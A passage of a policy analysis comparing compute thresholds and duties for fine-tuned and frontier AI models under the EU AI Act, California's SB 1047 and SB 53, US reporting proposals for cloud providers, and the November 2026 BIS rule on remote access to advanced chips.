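This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so publication gives much less relief than it did under the AI Diffusion Rule. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet a condition for systemic risk, which can be before training starts. A modifier that exceeds the one-third limit on a base model with systemic risk takes on all these duties.

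A modifier can also create a model with systemic risk from a base that has none, because the wider count includes the compute used to train any weights the developer starts from. Both of Cursor's Composer models passed the one-third limit, and their estimated totals exceed 10²⁵ operations, although their base model's total does not. If Cursor offers them in the EU, it appears to be the provider of models with systemic risk.

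Offering a model in the EU includes selling access through an app or programming interface. The Brazilian company in the earlier examples needed no American licence to sell access abroad, but selling it in the EU would bring the company under the AI Act. A company can also count as a provider if it only uses a model internally. The law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* gives the example of a financial company whose staff use its model to produce investment recommendations. Clients never see the model, but it is essential to the service they receive, so the company is a provider.

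#### Changes below one third

The one-third limit is only an indicator of the European Commission's underlying criterion, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Someone who removes a model's refusals using almost no compute might therefore become a provider. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third limit, which suggests that the Commission does not intend to pursue small modifications.

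*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by compliance professionals, says the test could miss changes that use little compute but greatly affect a model's risks, and that downstream companies would find compute hard to measure. It cites the scholars Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who would treat a modification as substantial if it changed the model's behaviour or risks, regardless of the compute used. That would cover more of the dangerous cases, but a company could not know whether the law applied until it had tested its model.

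It is also unclear who is responsible for a modification below the limit. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, the guidelines imply that the original provider is responsible. This could work for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through its own service, but it makes little sense for an open-weight model, whose developer may not know that the modified version exists.

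### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, require measures to reduce risk, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues find it unclear what this means for a company that modifies one of those older models in the meantime.

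The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, put the number of recipients at more than thirty. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that the AI Office expected recipients to have already checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. A large fine-tuner could hardly do that without comparing its own compute with the base model's.

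As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not revised the guidelines or treated any modifier as a provider, although Cursor's figures suggest that at least one company may already qualify. The Commission has been more concerned with the largest developers. In September, after incidents involving AI agents, a spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

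Staffing may also limit how many modifiers the Commission can examine. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Most cases may never reach a formal investigation, because the Commission prefers to hold technical discussions with providers first and use its formal powers for cases those discussions do not resolve (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

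### SB 1047: a fixed amount and a cost

California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047) in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explained that a copy modified with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have remained a derivative of the original.

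SB 1047 therefore addressed the gap that Orrick found in the European guidelines by leaving the original developer with duties concerning lightly modified copies. These duties would have been heavy for a company that published its weights, because it could not supervise everyone who downloaded them.

An earlier draft of the bill apparently set the threshold at a quarter of the base model's compute instead of a fixed amount. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage that would have required developers to give fine-tuners enough information to work out whether they had reached the threshold. A share-based test needs such a duty to work reliably, but the European guidelines address missing information only through the substitute limits. The fixed amount in the final bill made disclosure largely unnecessary, since a fine-tuner only had to know that the base was a covered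 model.

The $10 million condition would have made little difference at first. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million, so the hourly price would have had to fall below about $0.48 before the condition exempted anyone. The $100 million condition for new models could have mattered sooner. On the same assumptions, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million in 16-bit format but $70 million in 8-bit, so a developer could have escaped the definition by training in 8-bit, even if the model was just as capable.

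These exemptions would have grown as computing became cheaper. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have adjusted the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the cost threshold, which would have risen with inflation.

### SB 53: a cumulative total

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has no cost condition. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

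A small final run can therefore change a model's status. If training the base model took 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuning it with another 2 × 10²⁴, only 2 percent of the total, makes it a frontier model. If the original developer did both runs, it clearly has to comply.

It is less clear whether the law covers a separate company that did only the second run. The California Legislature's *SB 53* places the duties on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who trains a frontier model and uses, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The more natural reading is that the company's own computing must exceed 10²⁶ operations, so a small fine-tuner is exempt even though its model is a frontier model. But the rule for counting includes the original run, and a regulator could argue that those operations count towards the fine-tuner's total. The first reading spares a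 company that spent less than $3 million on computing, but it may leave nobody responsible for the modified version, since an original developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would not have trained a frontier model either.

### Comparing the thresholds

The table applies the three tests to five hypothetical derived models. It assumes that fine-tuners know how much compute was used to train the base model, and that every base model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations also met SB 1047's cost condition.

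| Base model | Fine-tuning | EU: is the modifier a provider? | SB 1047: a new covered model? | SB 53: total above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 7.4 × 10²² | Yes (44%) | No | No |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes (500%) | No | No |
| 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | No (2%) | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | Yes (40%) | Yes | Yes |
| 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁵ | No (4%) | Yes | Yes |

The tests agree only on the fourth model. The second, which resembles Cursor's Composer 2.5, shows a weakness in SB 1047. Most of its training is new and the fine-tuning reaches the fixed amount, but the base is too small to be a covered model, so the bill's fine-tuning provision does not apply.

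The fifth shows the weakness of setting the threshold as a share of the base model's computing. Its modifier spends about $56 million on computing and could change the model greatly, yet stays far below one third because the base model is so large. As base models grow, the EU test allows more fine-tuning before the modifier becomes responsible. A fixed amount avoids this problem, but it becomes easier to exceed as computing gets cheaper.

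A cumulative total is most useful for deciding whether a model as a whole is powerful enough to regulate. It is a poor way to decide who should be responsible, because it does not distinguish a company that did 98 percent of the training from one that did 2 percent. The European system uses a total to classify the model and a share to identify its provider. The AI Diffusion Rule combined a total with a share and a fixed allowance, which avoided the result for the third model.

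SB 1047 came closest to addressing how cheaply safeguards can be removed, because it would have required the original developer to consider what others might do with modified copies.

### Disclosure instead of permission

SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information and report to the state, and they do not have to wait for approval before releasing a model. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending risk assessments to the state's emergency services office, and reporting critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue below $500 million have lighter duties.

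SB 1047 would have gone further by prohibiting developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable critical harm. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law. Even under SB 1047, the developer would have made the initial judgement about risk and faced the consequences if it was wrong. EU providers are in a similar position because the Commission can order a recall but does not approve models before release.

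Endal and colleagues describe a cautious approach to an unclear threshold, in which a company documents every modification, whether or not it is legally a provider. One business they studied, which built chatbots on GPT-4 without retraining it, concluded that it was not a provider but still kept technical documentation because it needed most of it for development. A company unsure whether its model fell under 4E091 had no equally easy precaution, because if it applied for a licence for a second-tier customer, it could expect BIS to refuse.

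Disclosure also gives the regulator less control than licensing. A company can train and sell a model before anyone has checked its calculations, and if it publishes the weights, a recall cannot retrieve downloaded copies. A licence requirement can in principle prevent a transfer, but only if the government knows about the model in time.

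## Early US plans to watch large training runs through clusters and cloud providers

The US government began working on ways to find out about large training runs more than a year before the AI Diffusion Rule. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers, owners of very large computing clusters, and cloud companies with foreign customers. The department proposed detailed rules in 2024. These would not have required licences, but they were the fullest US attempt to define large-scale computing and observe it while models were being trained.

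### Thresholds for models and clusters

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), set temporary thresholds that applied until the department wrote its own. A developer had to report a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. A training run of that size costs about $140,000 at $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation. The lower threshold would usually not have applied to a general-purpose open model fine-tuned on DNA, because most of its training data would still have been ordinary text.

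The developer had to describe its training plans, say who held the weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of safety tests. The owner of a large cluster had to report the cluster's location and computing power. The order defined such a cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre that were "transitively connected" by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of fast links joins them, even if they have no direct link.

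The network condition separates a cluster that can train one large model from a building full of unrelated servers. In conventional training, the chips exchange weight updates at every step. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the updates total about 800 gigabytes in 16-bit format and would take 64 seconds to cross a single link of 100 gigabits per second. Real clusters use many links at once, but over ordinary internet connections the chips would be idle most of the time.

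Dividing 10²⁰ by a chip's peak speed gives the number of chips in the smallest reportable cluster:

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The order did not say which number format to use, and the choice halves or doubles the answer.

| Chip | Chips needed, 16-bit speed | Chips needed, 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 51,000 |
| B200 | 44,000 | 22,000 |

It also did not specify whether to count the higher speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros in the data. Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high for that mode, so about 25,000 H100s would have been enough on the broadest reading.

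A reportable cluster is far larger than a fine-tuner needs. The owner of 10,000 H100s, enough to use up the AI Diffusion Rule's fixed allowance in 73 days, would have had nothing to report. The ordinary chip quota that BIS later set for an entire second-tier country, about 50,000 H100s, was half the size of a reportable cluster at 16-bit speed. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access uses a much lower figure, 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

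### Quarterly reports to BIS

BIS first collected this information through a mandatory survey sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing the most capable models. In September it proposed requiring regular reports, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

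The proposal kept the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and 10²⁰ operations per second but changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the required network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines share a data centre, so two buildings joined by fast enough fibre would have counted as one cluster. It also counted a multiply-and-add step as two operations and excluded speeds reached by skipping zeros, but still did not specify the number format.

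A company above either threshold would have had to notify BIS every quarter of its plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about training, security and test results, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

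BIS explicitly included fine-tuning in its definition of training, but its threshold applied to a "training run" of more than 10²⁶ operations, whereas the order had referred to a model trained with that much. If a company adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations to someone else's open model trained with 8 × 10²⁵, the derived model has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled it if the company kept it closed. But the company's own run is less than a third of the reporting threshold, so under the September proposal it would apparently have had nothing to report unless it also owned a large enough cluster.

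The wording is also unclear when one developer does all the training. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", without specifying where one process ends and the next begins. If pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning another 4 × 10²⁵, the developer could treat them as one run, which it would have to report, or as two, which it would not.

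Quarterly notification suits projects that take a long time to prepare. A developer that decided on a two-month run in late April and started at once could have finished before its next notification was due on 15 July. Runs of 10²⁶ operations are rarely planned and completed that quickly, but fine-tuning runs can be, and Thomson Reuters's final run took three weeks.

The duty also covered only "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. An American cloud company would have had to report a large cluster run by its branch in São Paulo, but apparently not one owned by a separately incorporated Brazilian subsidiary. A Brazilian developer renting the branch's cluster would not have had to report anything.

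### Reports from cloud companies

The Commerce Department had already proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any that trained a large model. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text.

Commerce had a legal reason to ask for reports instead of requiring export licences. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces it to a 2009 BIS opinion that a company providing computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to create technology and downloads it. BIS therefore had no obvious way to license the rental itself. The January proposal relied on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks rather than export law.

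#### Verifying customers

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. It would also have had to identify the customer's beneficial owners (anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it), record the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, and keep all these records for two years after the account closed.

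The provider also had to certify its procedures to the department every year. The certificate had to describe the tools it used to detect large training runs, although the proposal did not say what those tools should be.

#### What triggered a report

A provider had to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. The report was due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider gaining "knowledge" of it. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) explains that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability that something has happened or will happen.

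The proposal gave examples. If a foreign company signs a contract to train a model that meets the technical conditions, the provider must report it. The same applies if a US company invests in a foreign one by giving it computing credits and has reason to believe that it will use them to train such a model. A training job that does not meet the conditions at first becomes reportable if later changes give the provider reason to believe that the model will meet them.

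The department planned to publish the technical conditions separately. Until then, Order 14110 covered only models that both required more than 10²⁶ operations and were trained on a cluster meeting its definition. A foreign customer could therefore have performed 10²⁶ operations on 40,000 H100s in about 73 days without the order covering the model, because the cluster was too small to meet the definition even at 8-bit speed.

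The definition could have been too narrow or far too broad for fine-tuning, because it depended on the model rather than on the customer's share of the training. Read literally, it could have made even the lightest fine-tuning of a large enough base model reportable, since any learning from data counted as training and the result would still be a large AI model. No open model of that size was known in 2024, so the question did not arise in practice.

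#### What the report contained

The report would have identified the customer and its ultimate owner, with payment details and internet addresses. It would also have given the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. Finally, it would have given security details, including how the weights were protected and any unauthorised access to them in the past four years.

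The form had no question about whether the run started from an existing model or, if so, which one. The department could have asked in a follow-up request, which the provider had to answer within 15 days. But a government applying a test like the AI Diffusion Rule's 25 percent threshold would need the answer in every case.

#### Resellers

Many foreign customers rent American computing from a local company that resells it. The proposal made the US provider responsible for these resellers. Each reseller had to run its own identity checks and report large training runs to the US provider within 15 days, and the provider had to pass the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. The provider had to suspend service to any reseller that did not comply and did not correct the problem.

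The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million on the earlier assumptions, so a provider that failed to report one could have faced a penalty of about $280 million. Deliberate violations could have led to prison.

These duties would have covered a foreign developer's training only if a US company was involved. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in three weeks and 10²⁶ in less than three months. The January proposal would not have required a report unless the Japanese company was reselling an American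 service. The September proposal would not have covered the cluster even if a US company had owned it, because the cluster had only about a third of the threshold computing power at 16-bit speed.

### Objections and the revocation of the order

Law firms advising the industry objected first to the breadth of the cloud proposal. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues called the identity checks potentially burdensome and compared them to those in finance. They noted that the definition of cloud products included services that deliver web content, relay traffic or look up internet addresses. Probably no one could train a large model on those services. In *First proposed rules under Biden AI order issued*, Wilson Sonsini expected the rule to affect a comparatively narrow group, mainly the largest cloud companies and certain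 data-centre and internet firms. But it noted that these companies would have to determine for themselves which customers were training a covered model.

That would have been difficult without the technical conditions. Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the general definition could cover every sufficiently large model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated complaints about the burden and noted that other industries already had to identify their customers. The comparison works for identity checks, which a cloud company can do much as a bank does. It is weaker for training runs, because a cloud company normally cannot see its customer's model the way a bank can see the payments it has to report.

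Tan raises broader objections to controls on cloud computing, some of which also apply to a reporting rule. Checking customers raises costs and could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, and other governments resent American rules for facilities on their territory. GAO's assessments also suggest that BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware. However, Tan notes that US intelligence agencies may learn something about Chinese developers while they rent from American companies. A reporting rule, unlike a ban, would preserve that access.

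President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. BIS never introduced the quarterly reports that were meant to carry out the order, so companies only had to answer the January 2024 survey.

The cloud proposal had a second legal basis, Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. A March 2025 presidential notice on GovInfo, the US government's document archive, listed that order without marking it as revoked. The department could therefore have kept the identity checks and dropped the reports on AI training. AGORA still listed the rule as proposed that month, and the department does not appear to have completed it since. BIS had put a narrower duty on providers in red flag 28 of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it stopped enforcing that too.

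### What a cloud provider can observe

Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, but Tan points out that they have the technical means to do so. They can also learn a lot without reading customers' data, because they own the machines and bill customers for using them.

The bill is the most reliable record of a customer's compute use. The screening by H100-hours described earlier works here too, because a customer that has used fewer than about 14 million H100-hours cannot have performed 10²⁶ operations. A customer above that level is probably spending tens of millions of dollars under an individually negotiated contract, so the provider can ask what the chips are for.

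Power use and network traffic help to show whether chips are training a model or using a finished one to answer users' questions (inference). In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for days or weeks. Their power use is high, and it rises and falls together as they alternate between calculating and exchanging updates. Most of the traffic stays inside the cluster, and the system periodically saves a copy of the model to storage as a very large file. Chips used for inference are less synchronised. Their load follows demand, often with a daily peak, and short messages constantly pass in and out of the cluster.

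Reinforcement learning is hard to distinguish from inference because generating attempts is the same work. Cursor's Composer models and Harvey's Tenet relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so this problem is common in fine-tuning. Producing synthetic data looks like inference throughout, although its operations could count towards the training total under the AI Diffusion Rule. A company can also train on a cluster at night and serve users from it during the day.

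A classifier that is usually right may still be of little use if reportable training runs are rare. Suppose that 1,000 customers of a large provider use enough computing to pass a low threshold, that five of them are training a reportable model, and that the classifier judges 95 percent of customers correctly in both groups. It will probably find all five, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 995. Fewer than one in ten flagged customers would then be training a reportable model, which falls well short of the "high probability" that counts as knowledge, so the provider would have to question all of them. The problem is much smaller at 10²⁶ operations because so few customers use that much computing, but it grows as a government lowers the threshold to catch more fine-tuning.

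A cloud provider cannot reliably tell from power or traffic measurements whether a job started from a downloaded base model. Continued training uses the same calculations as training from scratch, so the chips behave the same way. The provider might notice a customer importing an 800-gigabyte file at the start, but that file could be training data or the customer's own earlier model. The size of the saved copies of the model roughly indicates its number of parameters, but that still leaves many possible base models.

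Even a cloud provider that knew which base model a customer was fine-tuning could not calculate the 25 percent share used in the AI Diffusion Rule or the one-third share used in the EU, because it can measure only the operations the customer adds. A fixed limit on added operations is therefore much easier to monitor through cloud companies than a share.

### Training spread over several sites

Each of these observations covers only one provider's machines. Tan warns that foreign developers could hide the size of a large training job by dividing it among several clusters. Each provider would then see a smaller job, possibly one below the reporting threshold. Tan also warns that shell companies can conceal who the customer is.

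Developers also have ordinary reasons to split training across sites, such as a shortage of power or chips at any one site. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, so the single-site condition in Order 14110 was out of date almost as soon as the order appeared. The September 2024 proposal covered sites joined by very fast links, but not training methods in which distant groups of machines work separately and exchange updates only occasionally.

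Methods for training a model across scattered sites had worked only at a modest scale when BIS made its proposal. In November 2024 the American company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations, slightly less than AI Singapore's fine-tuning of Llama and about 1/400 of 2.5 × 10²⁵. INTELLECT-1 was an early demonstration, so its size is a poor guide to what developers can do two years later. Fine-tuning also needs less computing than training a leading model from scratch, so it would become practical across scattered sites sooner.

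A government could partly correct for divided work by collecting reports on much smaller jobs and adding up those with the same beneficial owner. The January 2024 proposal would have supplied the ownership records for customers of US providers and their resellers. But it would have required a report only when a provider knew of a covered model, so the department would not have received reports on the smaller jobs it needed to add up.

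## The November 2026 rule on remote access to computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence for some foreign cloud computing. The requirement depends on the power of the chips that a data centre makes available to companies from China and other states under a US arms embargo, not on detecting training runs. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Its text calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, following an executive order.

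### Which data centres the rule covers

A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, the list of arms-embargoed states. The data centre can be in any foreign country. The rule applies if either the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

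Suppose an operator in Mumbai orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. Those 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence if it knows of the plan. If the operator rents out only 500, or 7.9 million TPP, the supplier doesn't need one. The threshold applies to the total, so two Chinese customers with 500 chips each would apparently count together.

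The requirement covers direct and indirect access "to or for" such companies, so the operator cannot avoid it by renting the chips through a reseller. The requirement would probably also cover an Indian contractor that used 1,000 H100s to fine-tune a model for a Chinese client.

Operators also have to count the chips across "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Building the chips into foreign-made servers does not avoid the rule. Export rules often exempt a foreign product with only a small share of controlled US content, but BIS ruled out that exemption here.

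The requirement can also apply long after a sale. If the Mumbai operator first rents its chips to Indian hospitals and later switches 1,000 of them to the Chinese company, the operator itself must obtain a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that provided this much computing to such companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which gives operators that expect to need more Nvidia chips good reason to comply.

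BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it did not think they posed the same security threat. The exemption is valuable to Chinese internet companies, but it makes the rule harder to apply. An operator can count the chips it rents to a customer, but to rely on the exemption, it has to know that the customer is using them to run a recommender system and not to train a language model.

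The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review licence applications case by case, without presuming either approval or denial. It took the same approach to some direct sales in January 2026, when it moved chips such as Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review for customers in China and Macau if the exporter met certain conditions. The policy leaves BIS free to approve harmless uses, but a data-centre operator negotiating a five-year contract has little basis for predicting whether BIS will grant a licence.

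### How BIS got round its own opinions on cloud computing

In 2014, BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully import an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. BIS also took the view that letting foreign users run a program on a US server was not an export if they could not download it.

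The new rule attaches the licence requirement to the chips, which were already under export control, rather than redefining the rental as an export. Whether a licence is required depends on who will use the chips. This is straightforward for a new shipment. For chips already in a foreign data centre, BIS appears to treat a change of use as an in-country transfer. The end use of the Mumbai operator's chips changes when it switches from serving hospitals to serving the Chinese company, even though the chips stay in the same racks.

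Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the earlier position but does not overturn it. For example, renting chips to a Brazilian or Indian fine-tuner still does not count as an export.

The approach also seems to leave out data centres inside the United States. A sale from Nvidia to an operator in Virginia is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, so it does not require a licence. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent more than 12 million TPP in Virginia without triggering the requirement that would apply in Mumbai.

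A bill in Congress could close this gap. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would allow BIS to directly regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, supported the bill because existing controls did not clearly cover rented computing. It also warned that the Senate version defined cloud services too narrowly. The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule.

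Opponents of the rule could cite the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked this power. BIS can answer that it is regulating the movement and use of chips, as it always has. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because companies from these countries already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves.

### A limit on capacity compared with a limit on use

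The AI Diffusion Rule's thresholds for models measured use, meaning the number of operations a developer had spent on training. The new threshold measures capacity, meaning the power of the chips available to a customer, however long the customer keeps them. Dividing it by the H100's TPP gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40 percent utilisation, these chips perform

760 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

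and would need about 8.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or 2.6 years, for 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That was the AI Diffusion Rule's fixed allowance for fine-tuning an open model.

A Chinese company that stayed below the new threshold therefore could not finish a fine-tuning run of that size in a reasonable time at one site, but it could do most ordinary fine-tuning. For example, AI Singapore's training of Llama on 200 billion tokens would take a little over three days on 760 H100s.

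A company above the threshold might still be doing only modest fine-tuning. Thomson Reuters used up to 368 B200s for its legal model, which total about 13 million TPP at about 36,000 each. If a Chinese company rented the same cluster in Mumbai, the data centre would be over the threshold, even though Thomson Reuters's final training run took at most a fortieth of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The main weakness of a capacity limit is that it ignores time:

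| Rental | Capacity | Over 12 million TPP? | Operations at 40 percent utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s for a year | 11.9 million TPP | No | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 H100s for a day | 158 million TPP | Yes | 3.4 × 10²³ |

The first customer does 27 times as much computing as the second, but only the second takes the data centre over the threshold.

A capacity limit is still much easier to apply than a limit on operations. A supplier can multiply the number of chips by their TPP before shipping them, but nobody can count a customer's operations until the customer has performed them. The supplier does not have to estimate utilisation, ask which number format the customer will use or find out how much compute went into a base model. Nor does it have to tell reinforcement learning apart from inference, because both use chips. Covering both suits the rule's purpose, since BIS was concerned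 about Chinese companies running advanced models as well as training them.

Customers can still divide their work among operators. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, none of which would be over the threshold. Together, the 7,500 chips could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 14 weeks. Conventional training would be impractical over ordinary internet connections, but generating attempts for reinforcement learning is easy to spread out, because each site only has to send back the results. The rule would treat the ten sites as linked if one operator owned them all and managed them as a single system, but ten operators that did not know of each other would have no reason to add up their chips.

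Like the AI Diffusion Rule's country quotas, the threshold allows fewer chips as chips become more powerful. It equals only about 330 B200s or 200 GB300s.

### Chip licences for five countries

The second main requirement depends on where the chips are going, not on who the data centre's customers are. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The same applies to moving chips into these countries from elsewhere or transferring them within one. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

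Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the required reports are filed. The reports are monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), and according to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file them.

An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, but a Brazilian competitor needs one. A French or Japanese company does too, although the AI Diffusion Rule put France and Japan in its first tier. The exemption gives local AI developers a reason to rent from American companies instead of buying their own chips. Harithas expected the AI Diffusion Rule to have a similar effect through its conditions for data centres.

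### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025. It removed the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, several licence exceptions and 4E091, the category for closed model weights. The foreign direct product rule for weights and paragraph 7's limits on training in approved data centres both depended on 4E091, so neither has any effect now.

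With the worldwide requirement gone, BIS went back to requiring chip licences for selected countries. These are the five new ones and the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which already needed licences before 2025. Group D:4 lists countries of concern over missile technology and includes the United Arab Emirates. India is in none of the three groups.

BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule: a licence exception for chip manufacturers and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The requirement for data centres relies on that worldwide scope. Without it, BIS would have had a weaker claim over Taiwanese-made chips in a country such as India, which needs no licence to import them.

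The new rule also makes it harder for some foreign companies to design advanced chips and have them made in a third country. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced designs are controlled data-centre chips, and BIS left them fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement.

### What a fine-tuner now needs a licence for

No general US rule now requires a licence to fine-tune an open model abroad, however much compute is used. The table shows how the current rules apply to a company with no parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The chip supplier would usually apply for any licence needed.

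| Activity | Malaysia | India | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a downloaded model | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Selling the closed derived model to a customer in Mexico | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Renting chips from a local data centre | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Importing advanced chips as a local company | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| Importing advanced chips as a US-headquartered company | No licence, but reports | No licence | Licence |
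| Providing over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence | Licence | Licence |

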